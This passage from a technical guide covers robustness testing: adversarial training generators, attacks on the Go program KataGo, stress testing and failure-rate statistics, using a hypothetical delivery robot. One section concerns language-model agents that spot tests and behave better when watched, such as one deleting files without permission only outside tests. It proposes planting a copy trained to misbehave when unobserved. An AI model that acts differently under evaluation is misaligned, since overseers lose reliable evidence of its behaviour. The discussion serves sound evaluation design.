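|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household tasks in a text-based world | 14.2% | 54.5% |
| BFCL | Calling software functions | 7.0% | 41.8% |
| API-Bank | Using software tools | 61.6% | 79.1% |
| Bamboogle | Questions that need several facts | 68.0% | 76.0% |
| TravelPlanner | Planning trips | 14.3% | 16.6% |

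The average rose from 33.0 to 53.6 percent, which supports claim A, but the gains were very uneven. The ALFWorld test divides each household task into single steps, and its 54.5 percent figure is how often the agent chose the right next step. An agent with that accuracy would complete a far smaller share of whole tasks if it had to get every step right.

Part of the improvement came from adjusting task difficulty to the agent's results, since an otherwise identical generator that wrote new tasks without learning from those results did 12.3 percent worse. On BFCL, GenEnv scored 0.458, slightly better than the 0.438 from training on more than three times as much data written in advance by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model.

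Other research groups created the benchmarks, so the test questions were independent of the generator. But every version of the agent also trained on a shared base dataset, and if that dataset included tasks in the same format as a benchmark, some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the format. This matters less for the comparison with the generator that did not learn, because both versions of the agent trained on that dataset.

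### Claims the tests support

All of the training results support claim A for the tests used. No study bounded regret over a whole level space, as claim B requires, or sampled test cases in proportion to how often they occur in real use, as claim C requires.

| Study | What training selected for | Test cases | Main result | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED and ACCEL | Estimated regret | Hand-designed mazes and terrains | Better than domain randomization on harder layouts | A |
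| Chen and colleagues | Various; one of 14 robust algorithms used a regret estimate | 220 changed conditions in simulation | Lead of 10.3 points, falling to 5.1 | A for the group; little evidence on regret |
| *LIBERO-Pro2.0* | Mostly imitation of demonstrations | 42 kinds of change in simulation | Average loss of 26.5 points from changes during a run | A for the fine-tuned model; evidence against inferring C from ordinary scores |
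| Seyam and colleagues | Collisions with a possible escape | Staged threats in a second simulator | Collisions roughly halved | A |
| Liu and colleagues | Likely collisions | New routes; 140 recorded segments | 3.1% collisions; paths 21.7% closer to the recording | A, with weak evidence on real images |
| Zhao and colleagues | Feasible failure and variety | Held-out simulated scenes; two tasks on a real arm | Gains of up to 43.8 points; best of four versions on the arm | A |
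| Guo and colleagues | Success rates near one half | Five public benchmarks | Average up from 33.0% to 53.6% | A |

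## Searching for failures the training generator did not find

Most of the studies above tested agents on fixed collections of cases. The delivery robot's developers also need to search for failures in the finished robot, and the search should not miss the same cases as the generator that trained it. Suppose ACCEL never produced scaffolding, rain and an oncoming wheelchair user together, because its edits rarely make the three changes needed. A second run of ACCEL would probably miss that combination for the same reason.

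### The worst of 10,000 random levels

The simplest search looks at a large random sample and reports only the worst part of it. Rutherford and colleagues proposed this as a replacement for hand-designed test levels, which they consider arbitrary and a poor test of whether an agent copes with its worst solvable levels. Their measure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average success on the worst α percent of sampled levels:

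1. Draw 10,000 random levels that are solvable.
2. Run the agent ten times on each level.
3. Pick the α percent of levels with the lowest success rates. If α is 1, that is 100 levels.
4. Run the agent again on those levels, and report its average success in the new runs.

The second set of runs is necessary because some levels look hard only through bad luck. Suppose the robot's true success rate is 90 percent on every level. The chance of six or fewer successes in ten runs is 1.28 percent, so about 128 of the 10,000 levels will show such a result. The 100 levels with the worst results will have an average success rate of about 58 percent in the first runs and about 90 percent in the new ones.

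The result can still be slightly too high, because levels where the robot was just unlucky take the place of levels that are truly bad. If the robot's true success rate is 50 percent on 50 of the levels and 90 percent on the rest, the true average for the worst 100 is 70 percent. With ten runs per level, only about 36 of the 50 bad levels would be selected, and the new runs would average about 76 percent. More runs in step 2 would reduce the error.

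For the delivery robot, step 2 requires 100,000 simulated trips. If each trip takes 2,000 simulation steps, running them all at URBAN-SIM's speed would take 21 to 31 hours, which is feasible. But a sample of 10,000 streets has only a 1 percent chance of including a street that the random generator produces once in a million draws. CVaR therefore measures how the robot does on the harder streets that random sampling finds easily. To find the rarer ones, the developers need a search that reacts to the robot's behaviour.

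### Go programs that lost to new attackers

The clearest evidence for training a new adversary comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves, and it plays better the more positions it examines before each move.

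Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversaries could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13 percent as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search.

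The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. But repeating the training against that program produced a completely different attack. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won 95.7 percent of games when the patched program examined 4,096 positions per move, and 72 percent of 50 games when the unpatched program examined ten million.

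The adversary lost to human amateurs. KataGo's estimated chance of winning against it typically stayed above 99 percent until shortly before KataGo lost the ring, often until the move before. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses. A Go expert on the team then learned the ring attack from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

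KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against a defended version that examined 32 positions per move. After the adversary was trained further against defended versions, it won 47 percent of 400 games, even though KataGo now examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences in the same way:

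- Practice positions: KataGo's developer continued to add hand-written ring positions to its training, including ones that online players had discovered.
- Repeated attack and defence: the researchers trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and did this for nine rounds.
- A different network: they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, instead of KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its view up from small neighbourhoods.

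The table shows how these programs did against newly trained attackers. The last column compares the compute used to train each attacker, including any earlier version it started from, with the compute used to train the program it attacked.

| Defended program | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
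| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

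The last figure is high because the transformer had a short training run and its attacker started from the original ring adversary. Training the attacker further against the transformer took less compute than training the transformer.

All three defences failed against new attackers, but the first two had worked against old ones. After nine rounds, the defended program lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers it had trained with. A test that used only those attackers would have made the program look nearly invulnerable. The defence also made the program weaker at ordinary Go, where it lost 66 percent of its games against the original KataGo.

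Developers can also learn from failed attacks. Three of the defended programs from the middle rounds seemed hard to beat, but the last attacker in the series beat them too. Tseng and colleagues think these programs were no more robust than the others, and that the attackers trained against them had got stuck during training. Similarly, the separately trained attacker won 81 percent of games when the final program examined 512 positions per move but only 4 percent when it examined 4,096. The 4 percent result alone would have made the program look fairly safe, but the last attacker in the series won 59 percent of games in that setting.

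*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later defence, a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. The original ring adversary played 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a ring. It won 70 percent of games against an ordinary network and 24 percent against the combined one. This shows that the combined network handles rings better, but the researchers did not train a new adversary against it.

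### How far Go carries over to streets

The Go adversaries' win rates do not predict how often a robot will fail in the town, because a Go adversary plans a whole game to defeat its opponent, while pedestrians are not trying to make the robot fail. A robot that loses 90 percent of its encounters with a trained adversary may still fail very rarely in the town.

The more general finding, that success against known attacks is little evidence of success against new ones, probably applies to the robot too. Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be unusually easy to achieve in Go, because the programs play far better than humans and an attacker can only make legal moves. A street allows many more kinds of disturbance, and the robot is much less skilled at driving than KataGo is at Go.

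Cooperative games are closer to a pavement, where people mostly want to get past the robot without trouble. In these games, an unrestricted adversary can refuse to cooperate. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes one that reduced every partner's score to zero by collecting no coins, which reveals nothing about the partner. The paper's method therefore requires the adversary to behave in a way that would make sense with some possible partner. An adversary restricted in this way still reduced one fixed policy's score from 240 to 4.6. The policy had learned to expect agents to always move around each other clockwise, and it failed with a partner that did not. A delivery robot could easily pick up the same habit if all its simulated pedestrians pass on the same side.

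### A new adversary for the delivery robot

The equilibrium check already included a fresh search against the frozen robot, so for this test the developers should change both the search method and the parameters it controls. Suppose the training generator was ACCEL, which set each pedestrian's route before the run began. The new adversary could be a reinforcement-learning agent that chooses each pedestrian's speed and direction every half-second, in response to what the robot does. Such an agent can find failures that depend on timing, such as a pedestrian who steps left just as the robot does.

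The adversary also needs a suitable reward. Interconnects' *Using RL's exploitation to debug*, a blog post that recommends this kind of search to robotics companies, suggests negating the robot's own reward. That is easy to set up, but it produces the lowest-return adversary again, which will tend to find environments where barriers block every route. In *SPHINX*, Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) warn that a search in a driving simulator may also exploit faults in the simulator or keep producing one narrow family of failures.

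The developers should therefore count a failure only if the robot could have avoided it. By Tseng and colleagues' definition, a system lacks human robustness if a person of ordinary skill could take over at some point and, without hindsight, consistently get a much better result. The developers could test this by having remote drivers take over from the delivery robot a few seconds before the collision, seeing only what its sensors show. If drivers who don't know what is coming avoid the collision nine times out of ten and the robot never does, the failure is avoidable and the robot's regret is high. If the drivers also fail, the developers should record the case separately, because it may still be dangerous.

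A test report should state how much computing the search for failures used. Tseng and colleagues measure a program's robustness by the least computing needed to train a successful attacker. They note that experiments can only give an upper limit for this number, because a successful attack shows that the minimum is no higher than what it used, but a failed attack does not rule out a successful one that uses less. Attacks on defended versions of KataGo took 5 to 26 percent of the computing used to train the program. These percentages may not apply to driving, but a team that uses a thousandth as much computing for the search as for training has little reason to be reassured when it finds nothing.

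A trained adversary is probably more useful when the level space is larger. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) compared adversaries that remove some of a player's options in small poker games. A trained adversary was 2.2 times as effective as random removal in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as effective in one with 5,531.

### The likeliest failures

A strong adversary can nearly always make the robot fail, so the developers also need to know which failures are likely. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) include probability because an oncoming car can always swerve into another car's lane at the last moment, which makes the mere possibility of a collision uninformative.

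The method treats the robot and the simulator as a black box. At each time step t, a search algorithm chooses a disturbance xₜ, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's change of direction. A probability model p gives the likelihood of that disturbance in the current situation sₜ. The search then looks for the sequence that maximizes

Σₜ log p(xₜ | sₜ), provided that the run ends in a failure.

Adding the log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) explains that the usual reward also subtracts the miss distance, to guide the search before it has found any failure. A run in which the robot passes 20 centimetres from a pedestrian therefore scores better than an equally likely run in which it passes two metres away.

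Suppose the search finds two collisions. In the first, a cyclist turns sharply into the robot, which has a probability of 1 in 10 million under the model. In the second, the pavement is wet (1 in 10) and a pedestrian stops abruptly (1 in 100), for a combined probability of 1 in 1,000. The log-probabilities are −16.1 and −6.9, so the method reports the second collision.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of impending collisions, and reported the most likely near-collisions to the system's development team. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to self-driving cars. Its deep reinforcement-learning search found likelier failures than a tree search did, and found them more efficiently. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses the method for ships.

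A differential version runs two systems side by side and searches for likely events in which the new system fails and the older one does not. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor. The delivery-robot team could compare its robot with one trained by domain randomization. Each failure the search finds is one that the other policy avoided under the same disturbances, so it is also evidence of regret.

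The result is only as good as the probability model. If the model gives people almost no chance of stepping backwards, collisions with people who do will rank too low. Lee and colleagues also assume that disturbances at different times are independent, given the current situation. But whether it is raining now depends on whether it was raining half a second ago, so the simulator should draw the weather once at the start of a run or include it in the situation.

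The method also reports single sequences, and the likeliest sequence does not always belong to the likeliest kind of failure. One kind might happen in only one way, with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Another might happen in 5,000 ways, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, for a total of 5 percent. Adaptive stress testing would report the first kind. The method shows developers what to repair first, but it does not give them a failure rate.

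### A map of different failures

Quality-diversity search looks for many different failures instead of the single worst or likeliest one. Q-DEG used this approach to generate training environments for a robot arm, and developers can use it purely as a test:

1. Choose two properties that should vary, such as the width of the pavement and the number of pedestrians. Divide each into ten ranges, which gives a grid of 100 cells.
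2. Take a street from the grid, change it slightly and run the robot on it.
3. Find the cell that the new street belongs to. If the robot does worse there than on the street already in that cell, replace the old street.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

The result is a map of the worst street found for each combination. It might show that the robot fails on narrow pavements at any level of crowding, but on wide ones only when they are nearly empty and the robot drives fast. A search for the single worst street would probably have found only the failures on narrow pavements. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, a quality-diversity method that tests agents in multi-player settings. It is much faster than the attacks on KataGo because it does not have to train an adversary.

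A map also includes mild conditions, which developers might otherwise skip after the robot has passed a severe test. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tested eight autopilots and found that passing a critical test did not guarantee passing less critical ones.

Each cell keeps the worst result from many noisy runs, so the map has the same selection bias as the first stage of the CVaR procedure. The developers have to rerun the robot on every street in the final grid before reporting its success rates. The choice of grid properties also matters. If the robot fails only when the sun is low, and the grid does not include the sun's height, the search may find some of these failures but isn't designed to keep them.

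### Cases from people who have not seen the generator

All of these searches use the same simulator. A hand-made search space limits what adaptive stress testing and similar methods can find, as Do and colleagues point out. People who know pavements but not the simulator can suggest cases outside it. The developers could ask wheelchair users, guide-dog owners, couriers, street cleaners and the company's own remote drivers. None of them should see the list of free parameters first, because they would then tend to describe streets the simulator can already build.

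Each contributor should describe the case in words, including what the robot ought to do. An engineer then tries to build it in the simulator. If the simulator cannot represent the case, it belongs to the missing share, and the developers can try to stage it with a real robot on a closed course. If it can, they should make perhaps 20 variants by changing distances, speeds and timing, because training on one version may not carry over to others. In the Go experiments, KataGo learned to handle the ring positions it practised but still lost to rings of a slightly different shape.

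Hand-written levels serve here to reveal kinds of failure that the searches cannot reach. Rutherford and colleagues are right that these levels are arbitrary, so an average over them does not estimate performance in the town. Expert knowledge can also help the searches. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) uses situations that experts consider critical to guide adaptive stress testing.

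The developers therefore need two collections of cases, one that engineers can use for searching and training and one that stays hidden until the final test. Someone outside the training team should keep the hidden collection. If the robot fails a hidden case and the team retrains it on that case, the case has to move to the open collection and a new one has to replace it, so that the hidden collection doesn't slowly turn into training data.

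### How much an unsuccessful search proves

Suppose all of these searches find no serious failure. Lee and colleagues note that methods of this kind generally cannot prove that failures are absent. How much the result proves depends on the search's power, which is the probability that it would have found a serious fault if there were one. If π is the probability of a fault before the search and d is the power, the probability of a fault after an unsuccessful search is

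π(1 − d) / (1 − πd).

Suppose the developers think there is a 50 percent chance of a serious fault. If the search has a power of 90 percent and finds nothing, that probability drops to 9 percent. With a power of 20 percent, it drops only to 44 percent, so they have learned very little from the search.

Developers can measure the search's power by planting flaws. One team makes copies of the robot and gives each a known flaw. One copy might brake at half strength when the pavement is wet, the sun is low and a pushchair is ahead. The team checks that each flaw causes avoidable collisions on at least one street the simulator can build. A second team, which does not know the flaws, runs its usual search on each copy with the usual budget.

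If the search finds 14 of 20 planted faults, its estimated power is 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 46 to 88 percent. But it may have found nine of the ten faults that depend on a single condition and only five of the ten that need three conditions together. Its power for corner cases is then about 50 percent, and finding none would reduce the probability of such a fault from 50 to 33 percent.

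Twenty full searches may take more compute than the robot's training did. The developers can use less compute for each search, which gives a cautious estimate of what the full search would find. They should also include faults that nobody planted, because a flaw written as a rule may be easier or harder to find than one that a neural network has learned. Ideal test cases are earlier versions of the robot with faults that the company has since repaired. In Go, developers can use the undefended KataGo of 2022, since a new attack method that cannot find its weakness with rings of stones is clearly too weak.

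*FaultGene* (2026) does something similar for self-driving software. It generates tests with sensor and computing faults, such as lost camera frames, and compares the results with known weaknesses. In both the generated tests and earlier ones, lost frames affected overtaking most and following another vehicle least. This match is a useful check on the generated tests, but it does not measure what share of unknown faults they would find.

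When searches do find failures, the overlap between two independent searches gives a rough idea of how many kinds remain unfound. If one search finds 20 kinds of failure, another finds 15, and 5 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. The two searches have found 30 different kinds, so about 30 are still unfound. The true number is probably higher, because both searches tend to find the kinds that are easiest to find.

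None of these measurements applies to faults that the simulator cannot trigger, such as failures with dog leads if it has none.

### Agents that may recognize a test

Unlike the delivery robot, a language-model agent may recognize that a task is artificial and behave more carefully than it would in real use, because its training data includes a lot of text about software tests and AI evaluations. Suppose an agent deletes files without permission in 1 percent of real tasks, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80 percent of the test tasks, the test will show a rate of only 0.2 percent.

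The strangest cases that a search for failures finds are often the easiest for the agent to recognize as tests. Developers can reduce this problem by building test tasks from records of real work, with realistic names, files and tool responses. They can then mix these tasks with real ones and ask people or another model to tell them apart. If the judges do no better than chance, the tests contain no cues that those judges can use, although the agent may still notice others.

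A more direct check is to give the agent two versions of the same task, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. If the agent behaves better when the signs are present, results from recognizable tests are too favourable. If it behaves the same, either the signs make no difference or the agent recognized both versions. To better distinguish these possibilities, developers can plant another fault by training a copy of the agent to misbehave only when it sees no sign of a test. They can then check whether their evaluation catches the misbehaviour.

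## Estimating the real failure rate and wording the claim

Claim C needs a failure rate, which even a thorough search for failures does not give. In the example, the claim is that the delivery robot fails on fewer than one in 10,000 deliveries in a particular town. The most direct evidence is a count of real deliveries and the failures among them.

### Counting failures

If the robot's true failure rate is p and its deliveries are independent, the chance that it makes n deliveries without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the developers observe no failures in n deliveries, they can exclude, with 95 percent confidence, every p that makes this chance smaller than 5 percent. This leaves failure rates of up to about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

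Establishing claim C therefore takes 30,000 deliveries without a failure. If one delivery fails, it takes about 47,000, and if two fail, about 63,000. Fifty robots that each make 20 deliveries a day would reach 30,000 in a month, so a company can test this claim directly if the typical failure is a parcel that doesn't arrive. But to show that fewer than one delivery in 10 million seriously injures somebody, the same fleet would need 30 million deliveries without such an injury, which would take 82 years. No number of deliveries can establish claim D, because 3/n never reaches zero.

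The rule also assumes that the robot stays the same throughout and that the deliveries are typical of the ones the claim covers. Even a large number of deliveries, if all were made during a dry month in June, would provide no evidence about how the robot performs on ice.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, road traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

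This is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 percent, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot establish that the cars are safe in terms of deaths.

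Liu and Feng call the underlying problem the curse of rarity. Dangerous events are rare and can arise from a vast number of combinations of weather, streets and behaviour, so nearly all test data contains almost no information about them. Improving the robot makes the problem worse, because halving its failure rate doubles the trials needed to demonstrate the new rate. In an earlier version of their paper, they mention demands that self-driving cars be up to 100 times as safe as human drivers, which would mean less than one death per ten billion miles. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take 30 billion miles without a death.

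### Testing dangerous levels more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials by making dangerous levels more common in the test and then correcting for it. Let P(x) be the probability of level x in the town and Q(x) its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ), where w(x) = P(x)/Q(x),

and F(xᵢ) is 1 if the robot fails on test level xᵢ and 0 if it succeeds.

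Suppose scaffolding, rain at dusk and an oncoming wheelchair user coincide in one delivery in 100,000, and the robot fails in 20 percent of these cases. Plain sampling would produce one such failure in 500,000 deliveries on average. The developers instead put the combination into half of 10,000 test levels, and the robot fails on about 1,000 of them. The combination is 50,000 times as common in the test as in the town, so each failure gets a weight of 1/50,000. The estimated failure rate from this combination is 1,000 × (1/50,000) / 10,000, or two per million deliveries, which matches the true rate.

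In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues used this method to test a complete driving system, from camera images to steering, on a simulated highway. To estimate P, they trained a set of neural networks to imitate drivers in recordings of American highway traffic. A search then repeatedly sampled scenes, picked out the most dangerous ones and shifted Q towards them. It produced dangerous events 2 to 20 times as often as plain sampling. They point out that the estimated probability is meaningful only if the distribution of ordinary traffic can be estimated from data.

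Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, achieved much larger gains by training the surrounding traffic. Their simulated vehicles drive normally nearly all the time, but at selected moments one of them carries out a dangerous manoeuvre with a learned probability. To learn when to do this, the method discards the time steps in which no crash is close, which is more than 99 percent of them. The table shows how many test drives were necessary to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent:

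| Test | Plain sampling | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

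On the track, a real car drove in simulated traffic. In the 400-metre test, the simulated car crashed about once in six million drives in normal traffic and once in 300 drives in the trained traffic.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, by which they mean that the expected result equals the crash rate in their simulation of normal traffic. They varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles but not, for example, the weather. The speed-up therefore applies to estimating a simulated crash rate, which may differ from the real one.

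The method may also be harder to apply to a pavement. Liu and Feng note that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most such tests involve short scenes with few other road users. A shopping street has dozens of pedestrians, and each makes a new choice every second.

### Missing a whole kind of failure

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if Q(x) is above zero for every level x where the robot can fail. In practice, Q(x) must also be large enough for such levels to appear in the test.

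Suppose the robot's battery sits off centre, so the robot tips over if the pavement leans at least four standard deviations to the left or three to the right. If slopes follow a normal distribution, 0.003 percent of streets lean far enough left to tip it and 0.135 percent lean far enough right. The developers' search happens to find the falls to the left first, so they centre their test streets on a left-hand lean of four standard deviations. Each test street then has about a one in a trillion chance of leaning far enough right to tip the robot. After 10,000 streets, the estimated failure rate is very likely to be close to 0.003 percent, about 44 times too low. The estimate also looks precise, because the sample contains no falls to the right.

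Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove that this happens in a general version of the example in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. In one of their experiments, a sampler that concentrated on a single failure region consistently gave estimates about 50 percent too low, even though the apparent relative error was less than 5 percent. A sampler with two centres did well on the same problem, but a developer has to know that two are needed. The 2025 paper *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* describes the same error in an example with three failure regions. An existing sampler missed the third region and underestimated the failure probability, while a new one that drew extreme values more often did better.

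The generator that supplied the high-regret training levels is unsuitable for this test, even though it already produces difficult streets. If ACCEL's edits never lead to some combination of conditions, Q is zero there and the estimate leaves out every failure that the combination causes. A replay buffer also has no simple formula for Q(x), so the developers could not calculate the weights.

### Estimates with a guarantee

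Arief and colleagues replace the estimate with an upper bound. They train a classifier on an initial sample to mark out a region that contains every failure, then estimate the probability of the whole region. A poor classifier makes the region too large and the bound too high, but the bound remains valid. The guarantee depends on one strong assumption, that a robot which fails at some setting also fails at every more extreme setting. This is plausible for braking on increasingly wet paving, but it did not always hold for driving software in the tests on eight autopilots.

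Defensive importance sampling is a simpler safeguard that draws some of the test levels at their real frequencies. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) combine it with a bound that holds for any number of trials in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. They draw a share α of the levels from the region where they expect failures and the rest from the ordinary distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 5 when α = 0.8.

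In the sloping pavement example, 2,000 of the 10,000 test streets would now have ordinary slopes, and on average 2.7 of them would lean far enough to the right to tip the robot over. Each of those falls has a weight of almost 5, so even one would raise the estimate from 0.003 percent to about 0.05 percent and alert the developers. The developers would still have a 7 percent chance of seeing none.

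The bound adds a margin to the estimated failure rate. With 95 percent confidence, the true rate is at most

Z + √(2V ln 40 / n) + 7 W ln 40 / (3(n − 1)),

where Z is the average of the weighted failures, V is their variance and W is the largest possible weight. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a simulated car that has to brake behind another one. Their list of supposedly safe starting positions assumed much stronger brakes than the car had, so some of them ended in a collision. As the number of simulations grew, their bound approached the true failure probability faster than the standard one for plain sampling.

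For a robot that never fails in the test, however, a simpler argument gives a tighter bound than the formula. With n = 10,000 and W = 5, the formula gives 0.43 percent. But the real failure rate is at most five times the rate in the test, and the rule of three limits that rate to 0.03 percent, so the real rate is at most 0.15 percent. Plain sampling would do better still, since 10,000 ordinary levels without a failure give a bound of 0.03 percent.

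The weights become useful when the robot fails some test levels. Suppose it fails on 100 of the 10,000 levels, all so rare in the town that each failure has a weight of 0.001. The formula still gives 0.43 percent, whereas multiplying the test's failure rate by five would give about 6 percent.

### From simulated tests to a real failure rate

All of these calculations concern failures in simulation. To get a bound on real failures, the developers also have to account for streets that the simulator cannot express and for streets where it is wrong about the robot. Every real failure falls under one of three headings:

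- The simulator cannot express the situation. The probability of this is at most the missing share, m.
- The simulator can express the situation, but the robot succeeds in the simulated version and fails in the real one. The rate of such cases, g, is the part of the fidelity gap that matters here.
- The simulator can express the situation, and the robot fails in both versions.

The rate of failures in both versions is no higher than the robot's simulated failure rate at the town's real frequencies. The developers measured the failure rate f at the test's frequencies instead. If no level is more than w times as common in the town as in the test, the simulated failure rate for the town is at most w × f. Adding the three parts gives

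real failure rate ≤ w × f + m + g.

Suppose the developers find no problems in any of their tests:

| Part of the bound | Evidence | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| w × f | No failures on 10,000 test levels, with w = 5 | 5 × 3/10,000 = 0.15% |
| Missing share, m | Engineers reconstructed all of 300 randomly chosen real deliveries | 3/300 = 1% |
| Fidelity gap, g | In 150 paired trials, the robot never failed in reality after succeeding in simulation | 3/150 = 2% |
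| Real failure rate | | 3.15% |

Each limit has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 15 percent. The total therefore holds with at least 85 percent confidence. For 95 percent confidence in the total, each limit would need to hold with 98.3 percent confidence, which raises the total to 4.3 percent.

More simulation reduces only the first part of the bound, the 0.15 percent. Testing on a million levels instead of 10,000 would lower the total from 3.15 to just over 3 percent. A company that advertised only the 0.15 percent would omit 95 percent of its own bound.

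The numbers also depend on two choices that are easy to get wrong. First, all three rates must use the same unit, here a whole delivery. If the 300 reconstructions had each covered half a minute of travel, a missing share of 1 percent could affect up to 40 percent of 20-minute deliveries. Second, the value of w depends on how often conditions such as ice really occur in the town. If the developers assumed ice on 1 percent of deliveries and the true figure is 4 percent, icy levels may be 20 times as common in the town as in the test, and the first part rises to 0.6 percent.

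Simulation does not improve the bound in this example. If the robot completed all 150 real deliveries in the paired trials, those deliveries limit its failure rate to 2 percent in situations the simulator can represent. Adding the share of situations the simulator cannot represent gives a bound of 3 percent with 90 percent confidence, slightly better than the combined bound, without using any of the 10,000 simulated tests. Reaching one in 10,000 through the combined bound would be harder than testing claim C directly. If the three parts were equal, the developers would need 90,000 flawless paired deliveries and as many reconstructions, rather than 30,000 real deliveries without a failure. The combined bound is mainly useful for judging claims that rest on simulation and for finding which measurement limits them.

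### Pairing simulated and real trials

Simulation can do more for an estimate when failures are common enough to appear in the real trials. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining many cheap predictions with a few accurate measurements, uses the paired trials to correct the simulator's average:

estimated success = average simulated success + average of (real − simulated success) over the pairs.

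Suppose the robot succeeds in 94 percent of all simulated deliveries. In the paired trials it succeeds 90 percent of the time in simulation and 80 percent in reality. The correction is −10 points, so the estimated real-world success rate is 84 percent.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried this on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. For one policy, they combined 60 real trials, each paired with a simulation, with 700 further simulations. Their 90 percent confidence interval was 0.16 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. By their measure, matching the narrower interval with real trials alone would have taken over 25 percent more trials for this policy and over 20 percent more for a second.

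These savings depend on how well simulated results predict real ones. The correlation was 0.72 for the first policy and 0.59 for the second. When the researchers tested the second policy only from easier starting positions, the correlation was about zero and simulation did not help. With 60 pairs, the interval had almost stopped shrinking by 5,000 simulations, because the remaining uncertainty came from the differences between simulated and real results.

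Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a related method for self-driving cars and a four-legged robot. They show that with unlimited simulation, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. A correlation of 0.7 would about halve the number of real trials. That saving is much larger than the one on the robot arm, partly because Badithela and colleagues use intervals that are valid even for small samples. Badithela and colleagues warn that the other method's intervals may contain the true value less often than stated, and in their own check that method became less reliable as they added simulations.

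Neither method solves the problem of rare failures. If all 150 paired deliveries succeed, the real results don't vary, so the developers cannot measure how well the simulator predicts failure. Luo and colleagues stress that estimating an average is only one part of validation, and developers also have to measure the worst outcomes and test known kinds of failure.

Developers can also choose which real trials to run. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a method that selects the most informative camera positions, table heights and object positions within a limit of 100 real trials. This helps developers find a robot's weaknesses, but the selected trials are not a random sample of deliveries, so the rule of three does not apply to them.

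### Standards and independent tests

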